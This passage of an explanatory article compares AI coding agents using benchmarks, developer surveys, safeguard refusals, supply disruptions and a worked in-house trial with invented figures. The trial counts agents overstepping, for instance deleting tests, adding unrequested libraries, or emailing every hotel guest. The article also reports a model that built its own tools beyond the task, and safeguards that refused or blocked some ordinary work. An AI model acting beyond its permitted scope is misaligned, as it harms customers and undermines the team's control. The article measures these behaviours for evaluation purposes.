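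Even a sound benchmark can make models look more similar than they are. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 74.9. Cursor's researchers point out that the two are much further apart on broader tests such as Terminal-Bench.

### What developers choose

Surveys show which tools developers use, and to a lesser extent what they use them for. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on more than 15,000 professional developers, whom the company, a maker of programming software, surveyed between May and July. In that survey, 90 percent used coding agents at work at least once a week. These are the shares using each product at work:

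| Product | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | – | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |

(Copilot had stood at 29 percent a year before the later survey.)

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) also puts Claude Code first, at 66 percent, but Copilot is close behind at 59 percent. These percentages probably refer only to people who use coding agents, about two thirds of Stack Overflow's AI users. If so, about 44 percent of AI users use Claude Code, near JetBrains' figure, and about 39 percent use Copilot, nearly twice JetBrains' figure.

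Differences in sampling may explain much of the disagreement. JetBrains set quotas by region and weighted responses by factors including familiarity with its own products, to represent developers worldwide. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

Popularity is weak evidence of quality. Between the two JetBrains surveys, the share of developers who had heard of Codex rose from 27 to 65 percent, which could account for much of its growth even if the product had not changed. Employers also choose tools for their staff, partly on price and existing contracts. Whether people want to keep using a tool is better evidence. By that measure, Stack Overflow found Anthropic's models ahead of OpenAI's, "though not by much", with similar levels of use. JetBrains found that about four in five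 Claude Code users relied on it more than on any other tool.

Both companies' surveys measure products, so they can't separate a model from its harness. Copilot, Cursor and several others also offer models from more than one developer.

The answers about trust are more useful to a buyer. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked 14,304 people how far they trusted AI output at work:

| Answer | Share |
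|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Their use of AI fits these answers. About 67 percent use it to write code in areas they know well and 61 percent to debug, but only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. A mistake in familiar code is easier to notice, and a reviewer can stop it before it reaches customers. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller poll from April, 60 percent said they don't let agents make system changes without approval.

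In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) dates reliable coding agents to November 2025. Before then, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly save him time. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model he used with it that usually got things right without correction, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and its Codex versions similarly improved Codex. A year later, he puts Claude Fable 5 and the later Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in a stronger class that can solve most problems given a goal and the right tools.

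Willison is one expert working mostly on his own projects, where nobody else has to approve the changes, and he didn't run controlled comparisons. His examples also show why ability and restraint need separate tests. When he asked Fable 5 to help with a display fault in a browser, it built its own screenshot tool and a local server to record what the page was doing. He presents this as a strength, but a company with strict rules about new software on its machines might see it as a problem.

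### When a capable model won't do the work, or disappears

**Safeguards.** Developers of strong models block some requests because the skills involved can also help attackers. Willison reports that Fable 5 would refuse security work. Safeguards can affect other work too. When Moonshot ran Fable 5 on SWE Marathon, they triggered a "fallback" on 35 percent of the tasks, which seems to mean that another model took over. Moonshot concedes that this may have lowered Fable's score. On one of Moonshot's private benchmarks, 10 percent of the tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguard.

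Moonshot competes with both companies, and its figures apply to particular versions and tests. Still, a team that pays for the strongest model should check how often that model does the work itself. Teams that defend computer systems may need a less restricted version, such as the one Cognition provides for SWE-2.1.

US export controls effectively banned Fable 5 three days after its release in June, and Willison did not regain access until 1 July. Open weights offer some protection from this kind of interruption, because the model's developer can't withdraw a copy that a company already runs on its own machines. The company can also keep its code on its own network.

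For the largest models, this protection is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. Most teams will rent K3 from a supplier and depend on that supplier instead.

A model's country of origin can matter even when its weights run locally. Two US House committees have already examined American companies' use of Chinese models, and a customer may forbid these models in its contracts. The restriction can extend to models built on Chinese ones, such as SWE-2.1, which comes from an American company but started from the Chinese model Kimi K3. SWE-2 Flash started from an American model.

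**Contracts between suppliers.** On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the editor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Its contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November and said it would not provide future models in the meantime.

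OpenAI never cut Cursor off from its models, although some accounts from the summer treat the cutoff as settled. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. The editor, which had been renamed Grok Build by then, now offers the whole GPT-6 family. The agreement also adds restrictions on how SpaceX can use the output of OpenAI's models.

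For three months, though, teams that used OpenAI's models through Cursor had to plan for losing them because of a dispute they had no part in. Even if the cutoff had gone ahead, they could have kept using the models by connecting their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices. A team that might need to switch should keep its instructions and tests in its own repository and try a second model in advance.

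### A small trial on a team's own work

No public score covers all four kinds of trust for a particular team, but a modest trial can. Suppose the company behind the hotel program wants to compare two models, A and B. It could proceed like this:

1. The team chooses 40 recent changes from its private repository, restores the code from before each one, and gives each model the request as someone originally wrote it. Since its programmers finished all 40, the team knows that none of the tasks is impossible.
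2. Both models work in the harness that the team uses every day, with the same tools, limits and AGENTS.md file. The team first checks that the harness handles each model's reasoning correctly. A copy of the mail server catches any message to a guest.
3. Before seeing any results, the team lists what counts as overstepping, such as deleting a test, adding a library or contacting a guest.
4. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote a patch decide whether they would merge it and record how long the review took. Two different people review the two patches for each task, because the second review would otherwise be faster.

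The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes | 28 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Review time | 14 hours | 8 hours |
| Cost of running the model | $120 | $30 |
| Attempts that overstepped | 5 | 1 |

If a programmer's time costs $90 an hour, review costs far more than either model. The total for Model A is 14 × $90 + $120 = $1,380, or about $49 per accepted change, compared with $750 for Model B, or about $31 per accepted change.

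Model B looks cheaper, but people still have to do the tasks on which each model failed, 12 for A and 16 for B. If each of these takes a person t hours, the full costs are

A: 1,380 + 12 × 90t

B: 750 + 16 × 90t

They are equal when t is 1.75, so Model A saves money only if a failed task takes a person more than an hour and three quarters. The team should prefer B for small repairs, but A may be worth its price for larger ones.

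The four extra accepted changes are weak evidence that A is better. Suppose the reviewers accepted both models' patches on 20 tasks, only A's on eight, only B's on four, and neither model's on eight. The models differ on 12 tasks, and if they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur about 39 percent of the time. At these rates, the team would need roughly 230 tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. Few teams will run that many, so most should act on large differences and treat small ones as ties.

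The team can test predictability by running ten of the tasks five times with each model. Each might succeed in 35 of its 50 attempts, but B might solve the same seven tasks every time, while A solves every task three or four times out of five. The team could learn which jobs to give B, but it would have to check all of A's results closely, which may be one reason that A's patches took longer to review.

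The team shouldn't average overstepping with the other results. If in four of its five cases A added a library nobody requested, a line in AGENTS.md might prevent that. If in the fifth it emailed every guest from the previous month, the team should treat that like a failed blocking criterion in FrontierCode and keep A away from the mail system, whatever its other scores. With that restriction in place, the team can give B the small repairs, let A try the larger ones, and rerun the same 40 tasks whenever a supplier changes a model or the team changes its harness.
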